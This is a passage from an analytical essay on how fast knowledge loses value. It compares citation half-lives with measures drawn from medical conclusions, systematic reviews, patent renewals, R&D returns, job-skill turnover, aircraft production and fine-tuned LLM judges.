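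1. Draw a straight line from the number of citations in the year of publication to the number in the paper's best year.
2. For each year up to the best one, subtract the actual number of citations from the height of the line.
3. Divide each difference by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and add up the results.

A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak scores 0. One with no citations until it receives 20 at age ten scores 90.

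The scores showed no gap between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties. Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, but this is only true of mild delays. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%, and a paper can reach that with no citations before age 12 and then six in one year. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, scored at least 318, which takes something like no citations before age 30 and then 22 in one year.

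Papers therefore rarely become famous after long neglect. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan describes earlier findings that a neglected paper's chance of gaining attention falls rapidly the longer the neglect lasts. A paper that has gone thirty years without citations will most likely stay uncited.

The score can't show how often papers regain lost popularity, because it only counts citations up to the year a paper was cited most. A paper that was popular in 1960, faded and then partly recovered in 2000 would have a low score. Ke and colleagues' results are mainly about papers that took a long time to first become popular.

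Papers that awaken often become useful for something new. Among the top 1,000 Sleeping Beauties, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of a small social network that split into two groups. The study attracted little notice for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data to test methods for finding communities in networks. Practical uses may also help awaken papers. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), more than half of the Sleeping Beauties in an earlier study of physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented.

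The ideas in some Sleeping Beauties were in use before the papers awakened. By Ke and colleagues' measure, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, which summarises many variables with a few, awakened in 2002, but statisticians had already been using the technique for decades. Ke and colleagues didn't test whether people were using sleeping papers without citing them, so some awakenings may just mean that researchers had started to cite the original source of a familiar idea.

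Rediscovery is too rare to affect the average depreciation of a literature much. But a low citation count is weak evidence that any particular paper is worthless, and the papers that are rediscovered can be important. Citations to the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete did not rise sharply until 1994.

### When citations overstate or understate depreciation

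Knowledge depreciates when it loses value to the people who could use it, so a drop in a paper's citations can overstate or understate depreciation, depending on why the citations dropped.

| Why citations fell | What happened to the knowledge | Citation decay as a measure of depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | The result turned out to be wrong | Understates it if authors keep citing the paper |
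| Replacement | The method lost value, but ideas behind it may survive | Often about right for the method; overstates it for the ideas |
| Absorption | People still use it | Overstates it |
| Forgetting | It kept its value, but few people benefited | Overstates it |
| Loss of interest | It lost value for now | About right for now; overstates permanent loss |

Replacement can also cause the opposite error, because authors may keep mentioning an old method as background after they stop using it. Suppose 60 papers a year use a method and another 40 only mention it. After a better method appears, 6 papers a year still use the old one and 40 still only mention it. Citations have fallen by 54%, but use has fallen by 90%. Trišović avoided this problem for language models by separating use from mention, whereas an ordinary citation half-life combines the two.

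Copied references can have a similar effect, since authors who haven't read a paper may not know that its result is wrong or out of date. Copying can also cause the opposite error, because a useful older paper may drop out of the recent reference lists that authors copy.

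## Measures of knowledge depreciation that do not use paper citations

A paper can stop being cited while its content is still true and useful, so some researchers have tried to measure the loss of knowledge directly. Medical researchers have checked how long published conclusions stay true or up to date. Economists have studied how long inventions keep earning money and how long technical skills keep raising pay. AI researchers have begun to test whether methods made for one generation of models work on the next. The resulting half-lives vary from under three years to 45 years, mainly because each study counts something different as a loss.

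Writers usually credit the phrase "half-life of knowledge" to the economist Fritz Machlup, who wrote a 1962 book about how the United States produces and distributes knowledge. It means the time that passes before newer work replaces or disproves half of the knowledge in a field. Half-life figures are hard to trust without a stated method. One popular claim is that the half-life of an engineering degree fell from 35 years in 1930 to about 10 years in 1960. Measuring that would require a list of what engineers learned in each year and a rule for deciding when an item had lost its value, and the claim usually circulates without either. The definition also counts replaced and disproved knowledge together, although replaced knowledge can still be correct, as with the slide rule methods that pocket calculators replaced.

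Neimeyer, Taylor and Rozensky asked psychologists to estimate how fast their knowledge ages. The estimates averaged just over 7 years, but ranged from 3.3 to 19 years depending on the specialty. They may not measure how fast the knowledge actually ages, because they are opinions that nobody checked against what had happened to the findings.

### How long medical conclusions last

*Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002) collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults from articles published between 1945 and 1999. Experts rated each conclusion as still true, still true but obsolete, or false (Clough, *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*). In 2000, 285 (60%) were still true. The researchers plotted a survival curve for the conclusions, using the same approach as for patients with a chronic disease. The conclusions had a half-life of 45 years,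 and only 26% survived for 50 years.

These two results don't fit an exponential curve, which would leave 46% at 50 years if the half-life were 45. The end of the curve is probably based on very few articles, because by 2000 only those from 1955 or earlier were at least 45 years old, and only those from 1950 or earlier were at least 50. Medical research also had lower standards when those articles were published, so their conclusions may have failed more often for reasons unrelated to age. The half-life of 45 years is therefore a rough estimate for one branch of medicine.

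Counting the findings that are still true overstates how much knowledge is still useful, because some of them fall into the category "true but obsolete". A trial from 1960 may have shown correctly that one drug works better than another, but that doesn't help a doctor who now prescribes a third.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007) used a test closer to what doctors need. It counted a systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the studies on one question, as out of date once new evidence substantively changed its conclusions about a treatment's benefits or harms. The study looked for later evidence that would justify updating 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005, each about a specific kind of drug, device or procedure. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) sets out the criteria the study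 applied to the new trials.

The median systematic review went out of date after 5.5 years, according to the summary quoted in Trip Database's *how quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007). New evidence had made 7% of the reviews out of date by the time they were published, and 23% within two years. These figures imply that about 9% of the reviews still current went out of date each year for the first two years, and about 12% each year from then until the median. The decline is close to exponential and starts at once, whereas citations to a paper first rise for several years.

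A review can need updating even though everything in it was correct. If a review finds that a drug works and later trials reveal a dangerous side effect, the original finding is still true, but a doctor who relies on the review could harm a patient. That is one reason 5.5 years and 45 years can both be reasonable figures. Another is that the sample came from ACP Journal Club, which selects research that matters to practising doctors. Reviews of neglected treatments would probably stay current for longer, because nobody is running new trials.

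### How long inventions earn money

Patent renewals provide a record of what inventions are worth, because in many countries owners must pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, assumed that owners renew a patent only while it earns at least as much as the fee. Suppose a patent earns £100 in its first year and revenue falls at a rate of 0.25 a year, while the fee starts at £5 and rises at a rate of 0.13 a year. The owner will stop paying after about eight years. If revenue fell at a rate of 0.05 a year instead, the owner would pay for almost 17 years.

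A few patents are worth far more than the rest. Pakes and Schankerman described this inequality with a Pareto distribution, which makes the share of patents still in force at age t proportional to

e^(−β(f + δ)t)

Here δ is the rate at which revenue falls, f is the rate at which the fee rises, and β is lower when the values of patents are more unequal. As in a reference list, the visible decline combines two rates. Pakes and Schankerman could separate them because they knew the fees, which rose at different rates in different countries, from 0.085 a year in the Netherlands to 0.143 in Switzerland. They used renewals from 1930 to 1939 in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and left out Germany because its renewals followed a different pattern.

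They estimated that an invention's revenue decays at a rate (δ) of 0.25 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.36. At that rate, revenue halves in about 2.8 years, with a range of 1.9 to 3.9 years. Earlier economists had assumed rates of only 0.04 to 0.10, roughly the rate at which machinery wears out.

A survey of about 35 firms supported the higher rate. The firms reported that the results of their applied research became "virtually obsolete" after 8 to 11 years on average. If "virtually obsolete" means earning 5% to 15% of the original revenue, the depreciation rate was between 0.17 and 0.38 a year. At a rate of 0.05, an invention would still earn 64% of its original revenue after nine years, which is too much to call it obsolete.

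Revenue could decline even faster for inventions in general than for patented ones, since firms tend to patent an invention when a patent will slow the loss. But Pakes and Schankerman stress that the knowledge itself doesn't become less productive. The owner loses revenue because competitors learn to use the invention or come up with a better one.

Old knowledge becomes less valuable to society when a better invention replaces it, but not when competitors learn it. Suppose a factory saves £100,000 a year with a secret process, and nine similar factories then learn it. Competition may wipe out the first factory's extra profit, but the ten factories together now save £1 million a year. The owner can lose revenue as knowledge spreads, much as an author loses citations when a paper's ideas become so familiar that people use them without citing it.

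*Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2020) uses US government data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how quickly past research and development (R&D) stops contributing to profits in high-tech industries. The rates varied by industry but were generally above the 15% a year that economists had traditionally assumed. A yearly loss of 15% means a half-life of 4.3 years, so most of the half-lives were shorter than that. Like the patent figures, these rates describe the research's value to the firm that paid for it.

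### How long skills keep their value

Wages and job advertisements offer another way to measure knowledge depreciation, because employers pay for knowledge. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, Deming and Noray (2018) found that the extra pay from an applied degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) starts high but falls by more than half in the first ten years of work, so its half-life is less than ten years.

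The advantage can shrink without any fall in an engineer's pay. Suppose an engineer starts on $70,000 and a history graduate on $50,000, and ten years later they earn $100,000 and $85,000. The engineer's advantage has dropped from 40% to 18%. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) explains this by the balance between the skills workers learn on the job and the old skills they lose. People in fast-changing jobs keep having to start again with new tasks, so they build less on what they already know than people in slow-changing jobs do. The pattern held after controlling for academic ability, which matters because the most able STEM graduates are more likely to leave STEM jobs.

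Deming and Noray measured the change in job skills directly by comparing about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had disappeared or become no more than a fifth as common. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. When they compared advertisements from the same employers for the same occupations, 29% of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% for computing and mathematical jobs and below 20% for education and law.

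Skills disappeared more slowly than these figures might suggest. About 16% of computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed at least one skill that was obsolete by 2019. The average advertisement across all jobs lists nine skills. If computing advertisements also list nine, and skills became obsolete independently, about 2% of the listed skills would have become obsolete in twelve years. Employers may also stop listing a skill because they take it for granted. About a third of the overall change came from demand for specific software, and a programmer could switch to a new tool while still using most of the same underlying knowledge.

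An organisation can also lose knowledge that is still valid. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* examines how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each of its 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. A common rule for aircraft makers is that the labour for each plane falls by 20% whenever total output doubles. Lockheed did slightly better than that at first, and its 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, when the 20% rule would have predicted a further fall of about 14%.

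Benkard found evidence that Lockheed's experience building planes depreciated over time. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when it fell, Lockheed laid off workers whom it often couldn't rehire. Union rules gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs when they became vacant, so one vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes, each requiring retraining. Lockheed also introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, and only part of the workers' experience carried over to it.

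Lockheed had lost some of the people who knew how to build the plane, but apart from that change of model, their knowledge hadn't gone out of date. Citation counts are a poor way to detect this kind of loss because they cover only written work. A research group could lose knowledge when its experienced members leave, even while its papers are still being cited.

### Whether methods for one generation of AI models work on the next

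AI developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, either to measure a new model's quality or to provide the reward during training. Many judges receive extra training on examples of good and bad answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges trained on older models' answers could assess newer models.

Singh and colleagues' main test used Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. The older models answered 17–26% of the problems correctly and the newer ones 42–50%. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, in both orders, and scored only if it chose the correct one both times, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. They trained each of three language models as a judge in three ways, giving nine judges for each generation of answers. The table shows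 the judges' average scores on problems they had not seen in training, calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Judges | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Training judges on older models' answers helped almost as much, in absolute terms, when they assessed newer models. It added 19.3 percentage points on average for newer models, compared with 19.4 for older ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers struggle to evaluate newer models, because all nine did worse on newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But untrained judges also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer answers were probably harder to judge.

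However, training on newer answers added about 23 points on newer models, so the older training provided only about 83% of the benefit now available. An invention likewise loses value when a better one appears, even if it still works as well as before. These judges therefore depreciated by almost nothing compared with their own past performance, but by about 17% compared with an up-to-date replacement.

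Trained judges' scores fell more clearly on unfamiliar problems than on answers from newer models. Judges trained and tested on answers from older models scored 4.6 points lower on new problems than on problems from their training data. Untrained judges scored only 0.7 points lower on the new problems, so most of the drop occurred because the trained judges had learned specific problems rather than a general ability to spot mistakes.

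Singh and colleagues also tried to update three of the older judges with a shorter round of training on newer answers. This raised accuracy on newer models' answers by 3.3 points for one judge and 0.7 for another, and made no difference to the third. Training on newer answers from the start had raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points. These detailed scores don't support their statement that the update almost closed the gap for two of the judges.

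A second test, with multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Judges trained on older answers did 0.1 to 1.8 points worse when judging newer models' answers, while untrained judges did 1.3 to 1.4 points worse. Training judges on newer answers instead of older ones raised their accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

These losses can't be converted into a yearly rate. Some of the newer models were much larger than the older ones, and some came out only a few months later, so the comparison is as much between weaker and stronger models as between earlier and later ones.

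Researchers could use the same design to find out how long a safety method lasts, by testing it on newer models and comparing it with both its original performance and a method built for those models. A detector of deceptive answers might still catch as many lies as it did originally, but far fewer than an up-to-date detector. This test requires an accurate measure of the original performance. When a method fails as soon as other researchers test it, as most of the defences examined by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did, the cause is weak initial testing rather than rapid ageing.

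### Comparing the rates with citation half-lives

The table puts the measures that have a half-life beside three typical synchronous citation half-lives. The yearly rates assume exponential decay.

| Measure | What counts as a loss | Half-life (years) | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions in liver medicine (Poynard and colleagues) | The conclusion is no longer true | 45 | 0.015 |
| Systematic reviews in medicine (*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*) | New evidence changes the conclusions | 5.5 | 0.13 |
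| Applied STEM degrees (Deming and Noray) | The pay advantage shrinks | Under 10 | Over 0.07 |
| Business R&D in US high-tech industries (Li and Hall) | R&D contributes less to the firm's profit | Mostly under 4.3 | Mostly over 0.16 |
| Patented inventions in the 1930s (Pakes and Schankerman) | The owner's revenue falls | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| Citations to journals, 1997–2013 (Davis and Cochran) | Older papers get fewer citations | 6.5 | 0.11 |
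| References in medicine, 2004 (Larivière and colleagues) | Older papers get fewer citations | 5.5 | 0.13 |
| References in machine learning, 2022 (Nguyen and Eger) | Older papers get fewer citations | 4 | 0.17 |

Unlike the other rates, the three citation rates include growth of the literature as well as ageing. If the literature behind the journal figure grew by 4% a year, subtracting that growth would leave an ageing rate of about 0.07 a year and a half-life of about 10 years. The same correction fails for machine learning because conferences have grown at 0.18 a year or more, and subtracting that would leave an ageing rate of zero or less.

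Growth in a field can also make the direct measures show faster depreciation, but in those cases the older work really has lost value. If twice as many researchers run trials of a treatment, reviews of it will probably go out of date sooner, and a doctor who relies on an old review will be worse informed.

Medicine is the only field in the table with measures of truth, currency and citations. Suppose that medical authors stopped citing a conclusion only when it was no longer true, and that the literature grew by 4% a year. With truth decaying at 0.015 a year, the synchronous citation half-life would be about 12.5 years, more than twice the actual 5.5 years. If liver research is typical of medicine, medical authors therefore seem to stop citing most conclusions long before anyone shows the conclusions to be wrong.

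The citation half-life in medicine equals the median time before a review needs updating. The exact match is a coincidence, because the half-life is based on the age of cited papers and the time to updating is a survival time, though it would make sense for authors to prefer the latest evidence. If the literature were not growing, the citation half-life would be about 8 years.

Revenue from inventions decays fastest, probably because it can fall for reasons other than the knowledge becoming false. For example, a competitor's copy reduces the owner's revenue even when the knowledge is still correct, current and widely used. The decline in the pay advantage is harder to rank because Deming and Noray give only a minimum for it, and part of it reflects what other graduates have learned.

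### Whether the measures rank fields in the same order

Even if citation decay gets the speed of change wrong, it could still show which fields change fastest. A rough check is to compare Deming and Noray's data on job advertisements with the shares of older references that Verstak and colleagues found in 2013. Computing changes fastest by both measures. It had the highest turnover of skills in job advertisements, and only 28% of computer science citations went to articles at least ten years old, the lowest share of any area.

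Job skills and citations also give partly similar rankings for the slower-changing fields. Graduates in history, political science and biology work in occupations whose skills change much more slowly than those of engineers. Older articles received 51% of citations in the humanities, 43% in the social sciences and 39% in the life and earth sciences, compared with 34% in engineering. Deming and Noray also cite a 1982 study by McDowell, which found that citations decay faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English.

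Business and healthcare don't fit this pattern. Business jobs had one of the higher rates of skill obsolescence, but 46% of citations in business, economics and management went to older articles, a larger share than in any area except the humanities. Some of the mismatch may arise because the citation category includes economics, whose graduates work in slower-changing occupations. Healthcare jobs had one of the lowest rates of skill obsolescence, but only 33% of citations in the health and medical sciences went to older articles, one of the smallest shares.

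A likely reason is that researchers in these fields do different work from practitioners. A nurse can use many of the same practical skills for decades while medical researchers keep publishing new trials. An office manager may have to learn new software every few years while business scholars keep citing old theories. In computing, researchers and programmers use more of the same tools, so their knowledge is more likely to go out of date at the same time.
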